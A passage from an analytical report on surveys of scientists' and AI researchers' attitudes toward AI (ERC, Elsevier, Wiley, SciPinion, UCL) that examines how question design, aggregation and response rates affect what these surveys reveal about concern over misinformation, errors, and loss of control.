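The ERC also asked respondents to describe in their own words how AI could develop the scientific process by 2030, and to name three key applications or advances. Giulio Ruffini, of the company Neuroelectrics, went well beyond the question. He expected AI to amplify scientists' abilities at first. Later, autonomous AI would take over science, working with people, who would have to set its goals carefully. After that, he wrote, "humans may be too primitive to be relevant to research", although they might still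 help by asking questions. He expected AIs to eventually become a new species.

The question did not mention control, danger or the replacement of humans, but Ruffini raised a central problem of alignment, choosing goals for an autonomous system, and described a future in which people no longer lead research. He did not say that this future worried him, and people who no longer contribute to research might still be able to stop an AI system.

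The report quotes only respondents who agreed to be named, and it does not count similar remarks, except to note that "only a few" mentioned a fully autonomous process. None of the ten risk items would have recorded Ruffini's view, so estimating how common it was would require systematic coding of all the written answers.

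## Elsevier's surveys of researchers and clinicians

The publisher Elsevier has surveyed about ten times as many people as the ERC, including people whose projects didn't involve AI. In its 2024 survey, 94% of respondents believed that AI would be used for misinformation, a higher figure than for any harm in the ERC's survey or *Nature*'s polls. But this figure is a poor measure of how worried respondents were, because of how Elsevier asked the question and added up the answers. Elsevier surveyed researchers again in 2025. Neither survey's published results include a question about loss of control or human extinction.

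### The 2024 survey

*Insights 2024* (Mulligan, Mansell and Goodchild, 2024) covers 2,999 people in 123 countries who completed a 15-minute online questionnaire. They included 2,284 researchers and 1,007 clinicians, with 292 counted in both groups. According to *Attitudes toward AI*, Elsevier's summary for researchers, the market research firm Ipsos ran the survey between December 2023 and February 2024.

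Elsevier weighted the answers by region and profession. Researchers make up about half of each total in the report, and doctors and nurses about a quarter each, although researchers outnumbered clinicians by more than two to one. The weighting by profession hardly affects the results on harms, because researchers and clinicians differ by no more than two percentage points on any harm that both groups rated in Mulligan's slides *Clinician of the future attitudes toward AI* (2024).

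Respondents considered AI's effect "on society and your work" and rated how far it would do various things over the next two to five years. Five of the items were negative:

| By 2026 to 2029, AI will ... | To at least some extent |
|---|---|
| Be used for misinformation | 94% |
| Cause critical errors or mishaps, such as accidents | 86% |
| Make physicians rely on it too much for clinical decisions (doctors only) | 82% |
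| Erode human critical thinking skills | 81% |
| Disrupt society, for example through mass unemployment | 79% |

No item mentions loss of control, extinction or weapons. The question was broad enough to include them, since it covered society as well as work and one item was about mass unemployment. The short time horizon, much like the ERC's, is a better reason for leaving them out than the question's scope.

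### What the 94% counts

Respondents could answer "a great extent", "some extent", "not at all" or "don't know". Elsevier excluded the "don't know" answers and combined the first two, so the 94% includes everyone with an opinion except those who answered "not at all". A chemist who expected a few people to post false claims written by AI counts the same as one who expected such claims to overwhelm the scientific literature.

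Market researchers often add the top two answers together, but the effect depends on how many answers there are. Elsevier also reported the top two for another question, which used a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". That total left out people who chose the middle answer. With only three points, the total includes the middle answer, which is the natural choice for anyone without a strong view.

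This scale easily produces high figures, as the positive items in the same question show. Among respondents, 95% thought AI would accelerate the discovery of knowledge, 94% that it would rapidly increase the volume of research and 87% that it would improve the quality of their work. The lowest total among the nine positive and five negative items was 79%, for both social disruption and increased collaboration. The 94% figure for misinformation is therefore no better evidence of widespread alarm than the 95% figure for discovery is of widespread excitement.

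Combining the "great extent" and "some extent" answers can also hide which harm people expected most strongly. Suppose that, of 100 respondents, 10 expected misinformation to a great extent and 84 to some extent, while 50 expected social disruption to a great extent and 29 to some extent. The totals would be 94 and 79, as in Elsevier's chart, but five times as many people would have given the strongest answer for disruption. The totals could also be the same if more people had given the strongest answer for misinformation. The report refers readers to a separate databook for detailed findings, but its chart shows only the combined figures.

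Elsevier also asked how concerned respondents were about the ethical implications of AI in their area of work. *Shaping an AI-driven future*, a chapter of the full report, reports that 85% had at least some concerns but only 11% had "fundamental" ones, so a total can be much larger than the share who gave the strongest answer. The split for misinformation may have been quite different, since almost everyone had heard of people using AI to deceive others.

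Like the ERC, Elsevier asked what respondents expected and then described some of the answers as worries. *Insights 2024* reports that 94% "believe" AI will be used for misinformation, 86% "are concerned" about critical errors and 81% "worry" about critical thinking, although all three figures come from the same question and scale.

Many respondents who expected misinformation were enthusiastic about AI. Among researchers, 41% called AI a welcome advancement in their area of work, and 95% of those with an opinion expected people to use it for misinformation. Even allowing for the excluded "don't know" answers, at least two-thirds of the enthusiasts must have expected misinformation. Some may have worried a great deal about it but thought the benefits were greater. Others may have seen it as a certain but tolerable nuisance, like email spam.

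An item on catastrophe would have been hard to interpret on this scale. Misinformation and unemployment come in degrees, so "to some extent" makes sense as an answer, but human extinction either happens or doesn't. A respondent who thought extinction had a 5% chance might have chosen "some extent" to express the uncertainty or "not at all" because it probably wouldn't happen. The combined total could therefore have greatly overstated or understated catastrophic concern. Grace and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking AI specialists about concern and leaving "a little" out of their headline figures, so Elsevier's 94% can't be compared with their percentages.

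### The main disadvantages of AI

Elsevier also asked respondents with ethical concerns, but no others, to select up to three top disadvantages of AI. The table lists the eight most common answers in *A future lens on AI*, another chapter of the report. The figure for lack of expertise is the average of the shares for researchers and clinicians.

| Disadvantage | Share of those with concerns |
|---|---|
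| Cannot replace human creativity, judgement or empathy | 42% |
| Lack of regulation and governance | 40% |
| Lack of accountability for the use of AI's output | 30% |
| Discriminatory or biased output | 24% |
| Dependence on outdated data or information | 19% |
| Lack of relevant expertise within organisations | About 19% |
| Hallucinations | 18% |
| Making culture more uniform | 18% |

The other 15% of respondents did not see the question, so the percentages are lower as shares of the whole sample. For example, the 42% who chose the first disadvantage were about 36% of all respondents, and the 18% who chose hallucinations were about 15%.

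The two questions produced very different rankings of respondents' concerns. When respondents rated each harm separately, misinformation came first and critical errors second. When they had to choose, AI's lack of human qualities came first, and hallucinations, the disadvantage closest to an "error", came joint seventh. A reader who saw only the first question might conclude that scientists and clinicians mainly fear false information, while one who saw only the second might conclude that they mainly want AI to have better judgement and stronger rules.

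Part of the difference comes from the limit of three choices. The chapter mentions 14 disadvantages. If respondents had spread their three choices evenly, about 21% would have chosen each one, even if everyone considered all 14 serious. So nearly everyone could be concerned about hallucinations even though only 18% chose them.

The lists also differed. The 14 disadvantages don't include misinformation, unemployment or the erosion of critical thinking, so their absence from the top places doesn't show how much respondents cared about them. One question was about the next two to five years, while the other was about disadvantages in general. To isolate the effect of the format, Elsevier would have had to ask the same people both questions, using the same list.

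Combining researchers with clinicians matters more for these disadvantages than it did for the five harms. Hallucinations were a main disadvantage for 25% of researchers but only 11% of clinicians. Researchers chose them more often than outdated information (21%). Clinicians chose the lack of human qualities more often than researchers did (45% against 39%), as well as a lack of expertise within organisations (23% against 15%). One nurse in China commented that AI could not replace practical experience and communication with patients.

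The most common choice is a complaint about what AI cannot do, which is almost the opposite of a fear of losing control. Someone could hold both views, since a very capable system might still lack empathy or moral judgement, but nothing in the answer suggests that respondents had such a system in mind.

### Whether broader answers could include catastrophic concern

Respondents who feared catastrophe could have expressed that fear through one of the broader items, since loss of control would count as a "critical error or mishap" and human extinction as a disruption to society. But Elsevier's examples, accidents and unemployment, pointed respondents towards more familiar harms. One doctor in the United States commented that they were "very worried about generative AI leading to clinical mistakes".

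The totals don't show how many respondents, if any, had a catastrophe in mind. The 86% who expected critical errors could include 20% of respondents who were thinking of an AI system that nobody could stop and 66% who were thinking of wrong diagnoses. The published figure would be the same if nobody had thought of such a system.

Fear of catastrophe is more likely to be found among the 40% who chose weak regulation as a concern, because people with that fear often want governments to restrict the most advanced AI. Alongside this result, *A future lens on AI* mentions that the chief executives of OpenAI and Google were among those encouraging regulation. It also describes the European Union's AI Act, which bans systems that clearly threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights. Its examples of banned systems are social scoring by governments and toys that encourage dangerous behaviour.

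Respondents could want regulation for many other reasons, such as protecting copyright, settling who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, or preventing discrimination. The figure is not an upper limit on catastrophic concern either. Someone who feared extinction might have doubted that laws would help, or chosen three other disadvantages. The 11% of respondents with no ethical concerns about AI "in your area of work" could not choose regulation, but a botanist, for example, might see no ethical problem with AI in botany and still fear what it could do to the world.

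Respondents could make at most three choices, and the shares for the 14 disadvantages add up to about 280%. No more than about 20% of respondents could therefore have chosen anything the chapter doesn't mention. The shares don't show what those choices were, if there were any.

The word "safety" could also mislead. When Elsevier asked what would increase trust in AI tools, 58% said their trust would strongly increase if the model were trained to be "factually accurate, moral, and not harmful", a factor Elsevier labelled safety. Training a model to be moral and harmless is close to alignment, but accuracy comes first in the description, and a researcher who only wanted correct references would have given the same answer as one who feared a deceptive AI. The 2025 survey's description mentioned accuracy and safety but not morality.

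The ambiguity of "safety" matters when others quote the results. Elsevier Researcher Academy's *How AI is reshaping research and publishing* reports that women in the 2025 survey placed more weight than men on "safety and quality" (62% against 51%). A journalist who wrote that women worry more about AI safety would be using the phrase in a way respondents probably did not mean. "Control" is just as ambiguous. *Benefits and risks of AI*, Elsevier's guide for institutions, recommends trusted content and human oversight so that institutions can benefit from AI "without losing control of quality".

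Elsevier also found that three-quarters of respondents expected to be given a choice to turn off generative AI in the tools they used. They were thinking of a setting in software, such as a search engine that offers an unwanted summary. People who fear loss of control have a different worry, that a system would resist being turned off or would have spread too widely for anyone to stop it.

Respondents had their best opportunity to mention catastrophe at the end, when Elsevier asked whether they had anything else to say about AI or the survey. A doctor in Peru wrote that AI is the future but "also very worrying", though the published extract gives no reason. A nurse in Mexico expected many benefits but feared that AI would "wreak havoc if false information is spread". By then, respondents had already rated misinformation, accidents and unemployment, and Pew Research Center warns that earlier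 closed questions make people more likely to mention the same subjects later. Mulligan's slides include some of these comments as illustrations, but no count of how many respondents raised each subject.

### The 2025 survey of researchers

Elsevier emailed researchers invitations to a new survey in August and September 2025. *Researcher of the Future* (2025) draws on answers from 3,234 of them in 113 countries, again weighted by region. Elsevier surveyed clinicians separately that year.

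According to Elsevier's web page for *Researcher of the Future*, the share of researchers who used AI for work had risen from 37% to 58%, and 84% had used it for some purpose. But only 22% considered AI tools trustworthy, while 39% considered them unreliable. At least 36% of researchers (58% minus 22%) must therefore have used AI for work without considering it trustworthy. This could be sensible if they checked its output or used it for tasks in which errors did little harm.

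Opinions on ethics were similar. *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* reports that 23% thought AI tools were ethically developed and 38% thought they were not. Objections to how companies develop AI could concern copyright, energy use, the treatment of workers or a reckless race to build more powerful systems. Only the last is closely related to loss of control, and the published figure does not separate these objections.

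Only 32% of respondents thought their institution had good AI governance, and 27% felt adequately trained in using AI. A respondent in Indonesia said that researchers taught themselves boundaries and best practices without official guidance. Governance here meant the rules at a university or company, such as which tools staff may use and what they must disclose, so the result does not show whether researchers considered government control over AI developers adequate.

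One question did concern a more powerful kind of AI. *Shaping the Researcher of the Future* (Verses, 2025) reports that 61% believed AI would be the creative force driving new knowledge. Verses, an Elsevier executive, presents this as a positive view of AI, much as the ERC listed autonomous research among the benefits. A respondent could also find the prospect frightening, because if AI drives discovery, people may understand less of what it does and find it harder to notice when it goes wrong.

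The 61% seems to conflict with the 2024 result that AI's main disadvantage was its inability to replace human qualities. Researchers may have changed their minds as AI improved, but the wording could also explain the difference. An AI system might generate most new ideas and still be unable to replace a scientist's judgement about which ones to test. According to a summary of the results of *Researcher of the Future*, 54% of respondents would not use AI to design experiments. If everyone answered both questions, at least 15% expected AI to become the creative force in research but would not use it to design experiments.

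The report's chapter on AI covers current use and perceptions, applications, knowledge generation, and what would help researchers adopt AI. Elsevier's summaries of the survey include no results about extinction, loss of control or weapons. The 2025 survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers distrusted tools they were already using, but not evidence about whether they feared catastrophe.

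### Elsevier's commercial interest

Elsevier sells AI tools as well as journals. *New report from Elsevier reveals corporate researchers ready to embrace AI* (2024), a press release about the 2024 survey, also promotes two of these tools. Scopus AI is a search tool that draws on material from more than 7,000 publishers, and SciBite Chat lets life scientists query their data. *Attitudes toward AI* presents its survey results and then assures readers that Elsevier's tools are "grounded in peer-reviewed articles".

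Several questions were useful for designing and selling such tools. Of the respondents, 57% said that training a model only on high-quality, peer-reviewed content would strongly increase trust in it, and 71% expected AI tools to rely only on trusted sources. In the foreword to the full *Insights 2024* report, Elsevier's strategy chief, Kieran West, concluded that high-quality, verified information would help relieve concerns about misinformation and inaccuracy. Elsevier has a large stock of peer-reviewed articles, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

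Elsevier also asked how likely respondents were to use "a reliable and secure AI assistant". Of those who saw benefits from AI in research, 94% were likely to use one to review earlier studies, find gaps in knowledge and generate a hypothesis. This figure combines three of the five possible answers, including "somewhat likely". The same method makes both demand for the product and worry about misinformation look nearly universal. The question also describes the assistant as reliable, which removes the main objection to AI tools, so respondents who would never trust a real assistant could still say they would use this one.

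The company's interest may also affect how it describes the results. SelectScience's *New Elsevier survey finds one in three corporate researchers have not yet* (2025), an industry news article, treats limited use of AI in companies as a "missed opportunity". A third of corporate researchers did not use AI for work, but some may have had good reasons, such as confidential data or tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences.

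None of this makes the answers false. Ipsos carried out the 2024 interviews, and Elsevier published results that could hurt sales, including the low figure for trust in 2025. Elsevier also asked about harms that better sources would not prevent. Doctors could rely too much on an accurate tool, perhaps even more than on an unreliable one, and a tool that worked perfectly could put more people out of work.

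Elsevier's commercial interest probably explains why its surveys include so many questions about trust and sources better than it explains why they leave out catastrophe. The ERC had no AI product to sell, yet its list of ten risks also left out loss of control. Elsevier's more recent *Corporate R&D of the Future*, based on a survey of people who work in or with corporate research, has a similarly practical focus on how organisations use data, evidence and AI to make decisions.

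## Wiley's and SciPinion's repeated surveys

*Nature* and Elsevier changed most of their questions from one survey to the next, so their results cannot show whether researchers have become more worried about AI. The publisher Wiley and SciPinion, a company that runs panels of scientific experts, repeated some of their questions, and both reported rising concern. Wiley found a large increase, mainly in concern about errors and privacy, while SciPinion's increase probably came from one additional scientist reporting strong concern.

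### What a repeated question can show

If answers to an identically worded question change between surveys, either people changed their minds or different people answered. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, can show which happened. Neither Wiley nor SciPinion presents its surveys as a panel, although a few people commented in more than one of SciPinion's polls.

Unless pollsters survey the same people each time, they can measure only the net change. If the share of worried researchers rises from 51% to 64%, 13 in every 100 may have become worried while nobody stopped worrying. Or 30 may have become worried while 17 stopped, which would mean that a year of using AI had affected people in very different ways.

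The same words can also mean different things to different people, or to the same person a few years later. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article, describes repeating a public poll with 500 American adults and interviewing them about their answers. They did not all mean the same thing by "AI". Scientists' comments in SciPinion's polls vary just as much. They mention self-driving cars, enzyme design and chatbots that help with grant applications. In SciPinion's 2025 poll, one respondent from the semiconductor industry praised AI design tools but called generative AI "useless destruction thus far".

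### Wiley's two studies

Wiley ran its first *ExplanAItions* study in three stages during 2024, according to NISO's *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025). In March and April, a survey about attitudes and behaviour drew 1,043 responses. Wiley then interviewed 18 researchers for an hour each to refine a list of tasks that AI might do. In August and September, it asked about 43 such tasks in a second survey, which drew 4,946 responses. Chemistry World reported that nearly all respondents had submitted an article for publication or planned to do so soon.

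Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 for the second study. The table's 2024 figure on guidelines comes from NISO, and its other figures come from *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 57% | 84% |
| Used AI for research and publication tasks | 45% | 62% |
| Worried about inaccuracy and hallucinations | 51% | 64% |
| Worried about privacy and security | 47% | 58% |
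| Held back by a lack of guidelines or training | 63% | 57% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increases in worry. With random samples of these sizes, the margin of error for the changes would be under four percentage points, even if the 2024 figures came from the smaller survey.

Wiley attributes the increase in concern to researchers becoming more cautious as they gained experience with AI. The figures fit this explanation well. Suppose that in both years, 72% of researchers who used AI and 24% of those who didn't were worried about inaccuracy. Then 51% of all researchers would have been worried when 57% used AI, and 64% when 84% used it. The overall figure would have risen because people started using AI and noticed its mistakes. However, it would also have risen if the 2025 survey had attracted more AI users, without anyone changing their mind. Elsevier found a large rise in use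 over a similar period, so recruitment probably doesn't account for all of the change.

Even as worry grew, 85% of researchers said in 2025 that AI had made them more efficient. If everyone answered both questions, at least 49% both reported this benefit and worried about AI's accuracy.

eWeek, a technology news site, reported that 81% of researchers in the 2024 study had at least one concern about AI. The most common were ethical issues (54%), accuracy (51%), privacy or security (47%) and a lack of transparency (46%). Respondents could choose more than one. According to Futurism, worry about ethics and transparency also increased in 2025.

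Neither of Wiley's announcements mentions loss of control, extinction or weapons. If the 2024 list included such an option, it was not among the four most common choices, so at most 46% of researchers chose it, a limit too high to be useful.

### A share of tasks mistaken for a share of people

Some news reports misdescribed one of Wiley's results by presenting a share of tasks as a share of respondents. Wiley announced that researchers believed AI outperformed people in over half of the listed tasks in 2024, but in less than a third in 2025. An article in The Register, excerpted in Briefly's *AI gets more 'meh' the more you use it, researchers find*, reported that 53% of respondents believed AI exceeded human abilities in 2024, and that less than a third did in 2025.

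The 53% almost certainly refers to tasks, since 23 of the 43 tasks is 53%. Wiley's 2025 announcement also gives the later figure as 30% "of use cases", which would be 13 tasks if the list was still the same length.

The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* reports that 62% of respondents in 2024 thought AI was better than people at preparing manuscripts, and 60% at processing large amounts of information. But 58% thought people were better at improving research methods and collaborations, and 59% at giving feedback and reviewing papers.

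Many of these majorities were small, so a slight change of opinion could have greatly changed the number of tasks. Suppose Wiley counted a task in AI's favour whenever most respondents thought AI was better at it. If support for AI on ten tasks had slipped from 52% to 48%, the count would have fallen from 23 to 13, even though average support across all 43 tasks would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Researchers may have lost far more confidence than this, but the count doesn't show how much.

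*How Are Researchers Using AI?* (Price, 2025) quotes *Nature*'s report that more than half of respondents thought AI outperformed humans at more than 20 of the tasks. This description is accurate, but a different majority could have favoured AI on each task. Readers may wrongly infer that the same respondents favoured it on more than 20.

The result for corporate researchers also complicates Wiley's explanation that experience with AI lowers expectations. Among them, 58% said their organisation provided AI tools, compared with 40% of all researchers, yet they had higher expectations than their colleagues and thought AI outperformed people in half of the tasks. Perhaps they had better tools, or did work that suited AI. Wiley could test whether experience makes researchers more sceptical by questioning the same people before and after they start using AI.

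The researchers were also judging the AI of August 2025, before AI systems proved major mathematical conjectures in 2026, so they might answer differently about newer models.

### SciPinion's yearly polls

SciPinion recruits experts to review scientific work and debate it over several rounds, according to SciPinion's *Our approach*. *Use of a 3-Round Modified Delphi Process to Support Rapid Peer Review*, by Hays, Carneal and Kirman, reports that SciPinion has more than 32,000 registered users. The company has polled these users about AI every year since 2023, but only a tiny fraction has answered.

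One SciPinion question asks whether respondents are optimistic that AI will improve their area of expertise or concerned that it will do more harm than good. It received 186 answers in 2023. SciPinion's *Scientists' Evolving Views on AI* compares the 2023 and 2024 results but does not give the number of answers for 2024. That number is very likely 126, because it is the only total from 100 to 190 that would produce the three published percentages, and a separate question in the 2024 poll had 124 answers. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from these totals.

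| Answer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Very optimistic | 26.9% (50 people) | 22.2% (28 people) |
| Somewhat optimistic | 41.4% (77 people) | 47.6% (60 people) |
| Very concerned | 5.4% (10 people) | 8.7% (11 people) |

Strong concern rose by 3.3 percentage points, but the margin of error on that change is about six points because there were so few respondents. The fall in strong optimism is also well within its margin of error of about ten points.

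SciPinion's figures point to a slight fall in polarisation, although it suggests that opinion may be growing more polarised. The combined share of respondents choosing the two strongest answers fell from about 32% to 31%, while the total share who were optimistic rose from 68% to 70%. Both changes are too small to mean much.

In 2025, SciPinion asked respondents whether their optimism had changed, and 210 answered. Asking about change directly is easier than running a panel, but it relies on people remembering what they used to think. The answer options were also hard to choose between. One respondent wrote that both their optimism and their pessimism had increased.

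SciPinion's *AI in Scientific Practice* (2026) added a question about whether respondents' views came mainly from using AI or from other influences. Only 62 people answered, so even if they were a random sample, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. One of them wrote that examples of problems "are highlighted weekly" but still expected AI to help researchers if people monitored it.

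SciPinion also changed how it introduced the polls. The 2024 introduction was about AI in academic work and teaching. The 2025 introduction mentioned society briefly but emphasised appropriate use, transparency and research integrity, and the 2026 introduction emphasised reliability and the quality of research. Respondents who read these introductions may have had different worries in mind each year, even when the question was the same. None of the introductions mentions extinction or loss of control.

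### Comments about control and catastrophe

Respondents could explain their answers, and a few raised control or danger without being asked. In the 2023 poll, one compared unregulated AI to a sports car without brakes, and another feared that "unintended consequences may be irreversible". A third thought people still had full control because "we do not have a self-evolving AI at this point".

All three had chosen "somewhat concerned", but optimists raised similar subjects. One somewhat optimistic respondent called AI a "good servant, bad master". Another, very optimistic, saw no danger for the next 20 to 30 years but found it hard to predict beyond that.

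None of the eight published comments from people who were "very concerned" mentions loss of control or extinction. This group had only ten members. Five of the comments are about students relying on AI, fake photos and videos, job losses, machines' mistakes, and researchers thinking less for themselves. One is a long note about cannabis. The other two praise AI, so the respondents who wrote them may have chosen the wrong answer.

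In 2024, SciPinion also asked whether AI would benefit society, which gave respondents a better opportunity to mention catastrophe. One feared catastrophic misuse, writing that AI could destroy everything in the hands of people with bad intentions. Another wrote that AI's usefulness was "overrated". Both had chosen "somewhat concerned".

### Worry about weak AI and worry about powerful AI

The respondent who found AI overrated was worried about weak AI, tools that people trust even though they don't work well enough, while the one who thought AI could destroy everything was worried about powerful AI, which could do great harm because it works so well. Concerns about loss of control are usually about powerful AI.

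Progress in AI can reduce some of these worries and increase others. A chemist whose chatbot stops inventing references has less reason to worry about errors, but more reason to worry about misuse or a lack of supervision if the same model can now plan a difficult synthesis by itself. One SciPinion respondent became more worried because of a lack of progress, complaining in 2024 that AI merely imitated existing material and sometimes hallucinated, then reporting greater pessimism in 2025 because there had been "no obvious improvements".

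Wiley's results fit a worry that AI is too weak much better than a worry that it is too powerful. Between 2024 and 2025, researchers became more worried about hallucinations and came to think AI outperformed people at fewer tasks. Both changes would tend to make loss of control seem less plausible. The AI researchers in Sandle's report had nearly the opposite worry, that AI systems would improve themselves.

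Weak AI can still do serious harm if people give it important decisions. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* quotes an AI researcher who was worried about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit and at others' expense, rather than about a superintelligence going rogue. Better technology would not necessarily reassure this researcher, because the concern is how people use it.

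The two worries can also rise together. A model that hallucinates a result is not doing what its developers intended. Someone might reasonably see this as an early sign of the alignment problem and conclude that its developers would have no better control over a more powerful model. Wiley's figures do not show how many researchers, if any, reasoned this way.

Surveys of the public offer some support for a connection. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns, including job losses and plagiarism, and found a strong common factor in the answers, meaning that people who worried more about one harm tended to worry more about others. But this compares people at one time, so it doesn't show that the worries rise and fall together over the years. For example, people who fear burglary may also tend to fear terrorism, but in a year with a terrorist attack and few burglaries, fear of terrorism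 could rise while fear of burglary fell.

Rising concern in Wiley's and SciPinion's surveys is therefore no more evidence of catastrophic concern than the negative feelings in *Nature*'s 2026 poll were.

Pollsters could separate the two worries by asking the same scientists each year how concerned they are that AI tools will make mistakes nobody notices and, separately, that AI will become too capable for people to control. SciPinion already separates some related opinions in its 2026 poll, *Which AI Models Do Experts Use and Trust?* It asks respondents how reliable they find AI models in their own fields and how much confidence they have in the companies that build them, so a scientist could rate a model highly and still distrust its maker.

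## What AI researchers named as their greatest worry

The ERC and Elsevier invited comments in respondents' own words, but neither published a count of how many people raised each subject. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI, and counted the answers by subject. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers. With related answers included, the share could be as high as 12.0%.

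### Who took part

Nobody keeps a list of the world's AI researchers, so O'Donovan and colleagues built one from arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They took 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or computational linguistics, which had 165,226 authors in total. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 authors, sent two reminders, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

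Invitations went to every selected author, not just the corresponding author, so a hospital doctor who had supplied scans for a computer-vision paper could take part, as could a sociologist who studied chatbots. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. The other quarter, about 1,000 people, included scientists much like those in *Nature*'s and the ERC's surveys, but the published results don't show their worries separately.

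Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had PhDs and 81% were men. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The questionnaire was available only in English, which probably reduced the number of Chinese respondents.

### Response rates of 7.6%, 5.3% and 4.3%

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. This is consistent with the polling-industry definition they cite, which counts partly completed questionnaires as responses. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished the questionnaire, and the results come from 4,260 of them, or 4.3% of those invited. The team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, so it presumably dropped the other 1,058 because consent was missing.

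In *FAQ*, which defends the survey by Grace and colleagues, Grace (2025) put the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and contrasted it with 15% for their own. The comparison is uneven because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. Counting everyone who began, the rates were 15% for Grace and colleagues and 7.6% for UCL. Counting only those who reached the end, they were 14% and 5.3%. Grace and colleagues still got about twice the response rate or more, probably in part because they paid respondents.

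Grace also objected that the UCL team had not been open about how it chose the people it surveyed. The March 2026 paper largely answers this by describing the search and the random selection.

The low response rate could have distorted the 3.4% figure, but probably not enough to change the broad finding. If researchers whose greatest worry was existential risk were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of those invited would be 6.6%. If they were twice as likely to reply, it would be 1.7%. For their true share to be 50%, they would have had to be about 1/28 as likely to reply as everyone else.

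### What the answers were about

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer. The team first tried software that groups similar texts, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand, giving each up to three categories. In RAI UK's article about the survey, the researcher who did most of the sorting acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. One respondent called AI a powerful tool that people could misuse "in the wrong hands". The team put this under "misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, but another reader might have taken "the wrong hands" to mean criminals and chosen "malicious use". The paper gives no measure of how often two people sorting the same answer would agree.

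| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Existential risk (16th) | 3.4% |

The shares for all 50 listed categories add up to about 137%, so each answer fell into about 1.4 categories on average. Some people named several worries although the question asked for one, and others gave a single answer that fit more than one category.

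No worry came close to a majority, so the low figure for existential risk is less striking than it looks alone. Two harms that score highly in surveys of scientists were named only slightly more often. Hallucinations and other problems with AI's performance came up in 4.0% of answers, and the opacity of AI models in 3.8%. Only about 22 more people named performance problems than existential risk. In Wiley's 2025 survey, by contrast, 64% of researchers were worried about inaccuracy and hallucinations. AI specialists may be less troubled by such errors than other scientists are, but much of the difference must come from asking people for one worry instead of several.

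The most common worries were about how people use AI. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%). RAI UK reported that about the same share of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk, so the large number of academics in the sample probably didn't lower the overall share.

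### Between 4.0% and 12.0% for catastrophe

The team sorted answers about catastrophe into several categories. Besides existential risk, at least four other categories could include such answers. Some of the answers mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

| Category | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | High-stakes decisions made with AI that may not be "aligned with our interests" |
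| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Safety | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable |

If no answer was in more than one of these categories, together they covered 12.0% of answers, or about 446 people. If they overlapped as much as possible, they covered only 4.0%, or about 149 people. The true figure is very unlikely to be that low, because all 149 answers would have had to be in "alignment and control" and in exactly two of the other four categories, while the average answer was in only 1.4 categories.

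The shares of the four categories about use add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers were in at least one of them, so few answers were counted twice. With the same overlap, the five categories in the table would cover about 11% of answers. The overlap may well be greater among these five, because a fear that AI will escape control and kill everyone fits both "alignment and control" and "existential risk". If the answers in this group were in an average of 1.4 categories each, the five would cover about 9%. The most plausible figure is therefore about 9% to 11%.

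Some of these answers may not be about catastrophe. The example for existential risk clearly is, and so is the one for disempowerment if the loss of power is permanent. But the team's description of disempowerment also includes a loss of meaning through automation, which could apply to a translator who no longer finds the work worthwhile. The example for safety is about AGI, but the category is for unspecified fears and might also include a worry about self-driving cars. The "alignment and control" category could likewise include both catastrophic and lesser worries.

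"Advanced AI" has the weakest case for inclusion, because its example expresses interest more than fear. Without it, the group covers at most 10.0%. Existential risk, disempowerment and safety alone cover at most 6.0%. One example per category is weak evidence for choosing between these totals, and only the full set of answers could show which is right.

Other categories may also include catastrophic answers. The example for "profit-driven" development is mostly about greed, but the respondent adds that "more intelligent will likely mean more risk". The example for environmental harm describes a catastrophe that involves no loss of control over an AI system. The respondent feared that AI's carbon footprint could worsen global warming "to the point society fails".

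The range of 4.0% to 12.0% covers only loss of control and existential risk. Its largest omission is mass harm by people who use AI. Malicious use and misuse together account for up to 20.5% of answers, which probably include those of any respondent who feared an engineered virus. According to RAI UK, few of the people who worried about misuse described a particular case, so it might be impossible to tell how many had mass deaths in mind, even from the full set of answers.

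Combining categories moves catastrophe up the ranking, but it also raises other subjects. Misinformation, manipulation, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling AI from people add up to as much as 12.5%. Concentration of power, the profit motive and criticism of technology companies add up to as much as 9.2%. When the answers are grouped this way, catastrophe is one of several fairly common worries, well behind harmful or careless use of AI.

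RAI UK's article acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. It still concludes that such fears are a small fraction of the total, which is true even at 12.0%.

### Belief in AGI

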